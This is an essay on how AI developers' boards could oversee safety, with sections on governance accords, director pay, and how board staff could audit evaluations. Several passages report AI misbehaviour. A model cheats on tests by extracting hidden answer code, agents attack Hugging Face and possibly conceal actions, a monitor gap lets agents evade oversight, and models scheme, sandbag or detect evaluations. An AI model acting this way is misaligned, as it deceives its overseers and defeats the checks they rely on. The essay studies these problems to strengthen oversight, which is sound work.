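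xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Directors at the top of that group have rockets, satellites and AI models to oversee, under a chief executive who is also the dominant shareholder. Private equity boards show that a powerful owner can be a very effective monitor of managers, but here the owner and the manager are the same person.

### The fourth layer of the White House Accord

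All five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia have promised more. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee should oversee the other layers, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

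This gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. But the published summaries include nothing about staff, money or minimum hours for the committee, and the text runs to a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The summaries also include no requirement that the committee choose the auditor, as an audit committee chooses the accountants. If executives select the auditor, negotiate its access and can decline to renew its contract, it fails most of the tests that apply to pay consultants, even if its report goes to independent directors.

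Business Standard reports that there is no common auditor or testing method and that the companies are to agree on standards among themselves. The Accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it morally binding, it gives regulators no way to demand proof that a committee exists or meets.

OpenAI had a committee that roughly matched the fourth layer two years before the Accord, although it sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with negotiated access. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators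 the same access as employees.

One of the four, METR, grew out of a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. That history probably makes him better at reading its reports, but the committee should have another member question METR about them. At the other signatories, an existing audit committee of independent directors could claim to satisfy the fourth layer on the day its company signed. Compliance on paper would therefore be weak evidence that oversight had improved.

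### What the EU code says about resources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about resources. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to a risk or audit committee of the board or another independent body. The company's leadership must make sure that everyone given such responsibility has suitable resources, including people, money, access to information and computing power.

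Computing power is an unusual item in a governance code. A chemical company's safety committee can send an engineer to inspect a valve, but repeating a test of an AI model requires running the model, and a large test may need hardware that the developer wants for its own work.

The code sets no amounts, and a company could argue that two analysts are suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company says it meets the code's safety commitments. Unlike the Accord, the code gives a director a text to cite when asking for staff. A Foundation director could ask OpenAI's executives how many people and how much money and computing power the safety committee has for its own use.

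### Scoring the three gaps

Part-time boards are short of information, resources and motivation. The table compares each developer's safety oversight with that of an ordinary large company's board. "Same" means nothing known about the company's structure clearly sets it apart.

| | Information | Resources | Motivation to put safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Better | Same | Better |
| Anthropic | Same | Same | Better |
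| Google | Same | Same | Worse |
| Meta | Same | Same | Worse |
| xAI | Worse | Same | Worse |

These are rough judgements about structure, and good directors can do well in a bad structure. OpenAI scores better on information because of the observer seats and the chair's right to safety papers, though its record with incidents in 2026 could justify a lower score. Its rule that only the mission counts improves motivation on paper, and so does Anthropic's Trust. Google and Meta score worse because their founders hold most of the votes and help build the products. xAI scores worse because Musk runs the business he controls and its directors have the widest range of subjects to cover. No company scores better on resources. OpenAI's committee benefits from access to the company's employees, but it has no staff of its own among them.

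### Why share awards could favour release

Board 3.0 might supply the missing resources by adding expert directors with their own analysts. But it would pay those directors mainly in shares, which at an AI developer could push them towards releasing a model they should hold back.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and a director holds $3 million of its shares. A new model will probably raise the company's value by 5%, or $25 billion. There is a 1% chance that it will instead cause a disaster that bankrupts the company and does $3 trillion of damage to other people.

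| | Expected result of the release |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | gain of about $20 billion |
| People outside the company | loss of $30 billion |
| The director's shares | gain of about $120,000 |

The release does more harm than good, but it raises the expected value of the director's shares. A disaster ten times worse would not change her expected return, because shares cannot fall below zero. On these figures she gains financially from release unless the chance of disaster is higher than about 4.8%. Christiano's 4% for the next year covers the whole industry, not a single model, but even a 4% risk from one release would not give a shareholder a financial reason to oppose it.

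In the worst disasters a director could lose her own life or family, and no share award would compensate her. The distortion from share awards probably matters more in incidents that seriously hurt strangers but leave directors unharmed, such as an attack on a hospital's computers.

The long holding periods in Board 3.0 would not make a director bear losses that fall on outsiders. The cost of a delay is also easier to see than its benefit. If a three-month pause lowers the company's value by 2%, a director with $3 million in stock loses $60,000, but if the pause prevents an accident, nobody will ever know.

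OpenAI's undertakings make the problem more acute. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, so a director with a large share award would have to ignore her own pay in each of those decisions. The Foundation has a milder version of the problem because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A 10% fall in the value of its original $130 billion stake would cost it $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could sincerely believe that a valuable OpenAI serves humanity, and they would find it harder to notice when this was untrue.

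Walker proposed paying bank chairs a flat fee with no bonus, and this suits directors who oversee AI safety too. Tying their pay to a low number of incidents would be worse than paying them in shares, because it would reward them for not looking for incidents. A company could still use Board 3.0 for commercial strategy if it left decisions about dangerous models to directors on fixed fees and gave those directors their own analysts. The 3.0 directors would then have better evidence than before when they argued for launching a model, so the safety committee would need staff at least as good as theirs to answer them.

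## Whether a board staff could check an AI developer's safety evaluations

Analysts who worked for an AI developer's safety committee would spend much of their time on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards hold. The developer's own researchers run most of these tests and then use the results to argue that the model is safe enough to release. The analyst at the chemical company could settle most disputes by checking the maintenance system, which recorded whether each inspection took place by its due date. But evaluations depend on judgement at every stage, and the people who make the judgements work for executives who want to release the model, so a result can be too favourable even if nobody falsifies a figure.

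### Choosing threats and drawing out abilities

Developers first decide which threats to test for. OpenAI listed four in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024): cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models that act on their own. In 2025 it dropped persuasion from its pre-release tests, saying it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the new rules also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. Another safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through usage rules, because it is hard to measure before release.

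Board staff could check this step using documents alone. They would compare the list of threats with last year's, ask who proposed each change, and see whether any of the year's incidents involved a threat not on the list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report left cyberattacks out of its main threats, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough. A committee should hear such arguments before the company publishes its report.

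The developer also sets a threshold for each threat, a level of ability above which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. A good test compares what people can do with the model and without it. To measure how much GPT-4 helped with biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet. It found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage.

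Thresholds written in words are harder to apply. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit and one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic had not yet published its own view on whether it had crossed the threshold. Board staff could ask a developer to write down, before testing begins, what result would count as crossing each threshold. The staff would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a vague answer.

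The testers then have to draw out what the model can do. It may fail a task because it lacks the ability, its safety training makes it refuse, the testers gave it poor tools, or it is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested an OpenAI model in 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual refusals, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading.

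Board staff could ask the same questions and, with access to the company's systems, look up the answers themselves. To do this, they would need engineers who have built safety evaluations, and enough computing power to run the model many times with better tools and prompts than the developer's researchers used.

### Three scores for one model

Scoring turns the model's attempts into a figure that the developer can compare with the threshold. METR often uses the 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks, measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

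In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
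| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a developer's rules require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's standard method but would under the other two, even though its behavior was the same. Each method can be justified. Cheating can be counted as failure because a model that steals the answer has not done the task, or as success because it has shown a skill that worries people who study cyberattacks. Excluding the cheating avoids that dispute but removes all the data on several long tasks, which provide the most information about a capable model.

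METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

Checking a score takes much less computing power than running the test again. Board staff would need the transcripts, which record what the model did and often its reasoning. They would also need the instructions given to the graders, which are often AI models. They should find out when the developer adopted its scoring rule. If it chose the rule after seeing the results, the committee should also see the scores under the rejected rules.

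### Safeguards and the case for release

A model with dangerous abilities may still be safe to release, or to use inside the company, if the safeguards around it work. One common safeguard is a system that monitors AI agents' actions and flags misbehaviour. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

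The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI employees, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

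Board staff could check an AI developer's safety evaluations, much as the analyst went back to the late inspections at the chemical company. They would need security engineers, access to the code and permission to attack a copy of the system.

Finally, the developer writes its case for release, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders have found weak arguments in such documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage was more favorable. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and thought that it generally presented the evidence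 clearly.

Reading the case for release is probably the check that needs the fewest resources, because it takes careful readers but hardly any computing power. It also lets board staff compare results from teams that may not talk to one another. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Either way, the committee would benefit from having one person of its own read all the results together.

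### Eight people and ten models

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, including updates and smaller versions, and its safety committee has a staff of eight who together work 16,000 hours a year. If a quarter of that time goes to staff training, incidents and committee papers, 12,000 hours remain, or 1,200 for each model.

Repeating all the developer's important tests might take 3,000 hours per model, so the staff could fully check four models and would ignore the other six. That guess is in line with specialists' output. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026, about four a year. METR also does plenty of other work, but it never tried to repeat all of a developer's tests.

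With 1,200 hours for each model, the staff could instead sample every step.

| Step | What the staff would do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and thresholds | Compare with the previous release and recent incidents | 80 |
| Drawing out abilities | Rerun two important tests with their own tools and prompts | 400 |
| Scoring | Reread 200 transcripts | 200 |
| Safeguards | Attack one safeguard and check that earlier fixes work | 320 |
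| Case for release | Trace the main claims to their evidence and write to the committee | 200 |
| Total | | 1,200 |

If the graders got 5% of the transcripts wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but if they got only 0.5% wrong, the chance would be 26%. Even rare mistakes can matter a great deal, since a few long tasks had a large influence on GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The staff might therefore pick 60 transcripts at random and choose the other 140 from the tasks that affect the result most. An hour is enough to check a short transcript, but an agent that works for days can produce millions of words, and the staff would need AI tools to search them.

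The deadline is a bigger problem than the annual total. If the final model is ready two weeks before its release, eight people working on nothing else have 640 hours, about half of what the sampling plan requires. They would have to start by testing earlier versions, then use the last two weeks to check how the final model differs. The committee could also limit them to 400 hours on each of six minor updates, which would leave 2,400 for each of the four major models.

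Some checks don't have to wait for a model's release. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to examine companies periodically, and the participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. Board staff could also check periodically, which would cover models that the developer uses internally for months before releasing them.

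Salaries of $1 million each would cost $8 million a year. Computing might add $4 million, if each model needs as much as the $400,000 that researchers at METR and Redwood spent on their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. That is 11 times the price of the chemical company's safety checks but a small expense for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Getting the computing power on time may be harder than paying for it. OpenAI limited how fast those researchers could use its model, and later raised the limit tenfold at their request. Board staff would need a guaranteed share of computing power, or executives could slow their work in the busiest weeks without refusing any request.

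### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best record of what a small outside team can do. OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed to it on 29 July 2026. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted computing credits. The three investigators describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

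OpenAI agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement left out four things a director would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a broader pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good.

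The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, they pointed out gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and they expanded and revised their report significantly as a result. They also spoke in some depth to nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or use the main model involved, which the company had locked away.

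Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Board staff would face the same difficulty. They might prefer a rival developer's model, but using one would send the company's secrets to a competitor.

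OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues had used more than 100 in their private version. They wrote that the report disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Unusually, they also said they had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. METR takes no fee, so the pressure came from its need for access, and asking who pays an adviser would not reveal it.

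Even a generous six days is less than the weeks or months that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take, according to The Decoder.

METR had longer at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other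 developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

Staff who report to directors avoid most of this problem, because the committee can read evidence the public cannot. But the public still has to trust the committee.

### The embedded assessors

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish described METR's review as separate from Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise.

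| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
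| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo has published the most detail on what happens when it disagrees with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

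Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds its own evidence. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what. Board staff could tell the committee what the engineer had said and that nobody had yet confirmed it.

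Many safety researchers think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce cannot make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. He adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

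METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was less extensive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's main points come from the published terms.

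OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The company also has a legitimate worry that an assessor who learns its methods might later work for a rival. The terms may be a sensible first stage, but the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an employee who could not read Slack and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would struggle to do the job.

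### The letter to the committee

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during that investigation. Mikita Balesni worked on keeping models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, and published the letter as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

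The fired researchers maintain that they worked within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The letter gives a different explanation for Wang's firing. She had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

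OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. They also repeated their commitment to embedded assessors and agreed about monitoring, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports Balesni's claim that the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

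An outsider cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI keeps most of the details private and the researchers are defending themselves. The committee could have its own staff read the policies that applied at the time, the messages to METR and the company's investigation file, and interview the three researchers and their managers. If OpenAI's account held up, the committee could tell employees so with some authority. Otherwise, it would know that people had reason to fear talking to outsiders, and perhaps to the board's staff.

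### Four kinds of checker

People other than board staff would also check a developer's evaluations. Many large companies have internal auditors, employees who test whether the company follows its own procedures. Governments also have institutes that test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

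| | Board staff | Internal audit | Embedded assessors | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to | Safety committee | Usually the audit committee and an executive | The developer, and the public after redactions | Government, and the developer |
| Independence | Good if the committee controls pay and dismissal | Weaker, because executives often influence careers | Separate employer, but the developer controls access | No pay from the developer, but access is voluntary |
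| Access | As wide as the committee's charter allows | Wide for records, less often for models | Negotiated for each task | Mostly models, sometimes before release |
| Speed | Can start the same day | Usually follows an annual plan | Fast in an emergency, otherwise slow to agree | Depends on when the developer shares a model |

Internal auditors could check much of the paperwork, including whether researchers ran every required test and whether someone with the right authority approved a change to a threshold. They already know how to trace a claim to a record, but few of them could judge whether a model was underperforming on purpose. A company could put AI engineers in the audit department, but the engineers would probably follow a plan that executives had helped write.

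Government institutes have expertise on weapons that a company cannot easily hire. They also find faults that developers miss. In 2025 the American centre examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before release and found two new security weaknesses, and OpenAI used the findings to improve the product. But an institute sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and has no duty to warn the directors. Board staff could ask for its findings and check that the developer had acted on them.

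Embedded assessors have the public credibility that employees lack. They could be more useful to directors if the committee chose them, set their questions and received their reports unredacted. Anthropic's trustees have something like this power, since they may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report. They had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi, who thought they should next time.

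Unlike outside assessors, board staff are always there, so they can check whether, after the last assessor left, the company did what it had promised, including making the fixes that METR and Redwood could not verify. They are also the obvious people to check whether the developer follows its own safety rules, a job that thezvi found missing from the four agreements.

### Scarce people and models that recognise tests

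Few people can do this work well, and they move between the organisations that are supposed to check one another. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo, which now assesses OpenAI. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A board's analyst would have friends among the researchers she was checking and could expect job offers from them.

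Staff who came from other developers would also know their former employers' secrets and learn new ones. Pay and clear rules can help with this, but not with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo on models that deliberately withhold or distort information. Training reduced this behaviour from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in another. OpenAI warned that the reductions may be partly due to the models becoming better at recognising when they are being evaluated. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It may worry more if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

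A committee that sees a falling rate of misbehaviour would then be in the same position as BP's directors when they saw falling injury rates. Its staff could compare the tests with the model's ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. If the model withheld information in four of every 1,000 tests but in 40 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, the tests would understate the problem tenfold. METR says the usual testing before release cannot settle whether tests understate misbehaviour, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems. Board staff could have that access permanently.

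Board staff could also test the monitoring system by planting fake records of misbehaviour. If they plant 20 and the system catches 15, it is missing about a quarter, so if it has logged 30 real incidents, about 40 probably occurred. This estimate holds only if real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind. If the model is trying to hide its misbehaviour, the true number would be higher.
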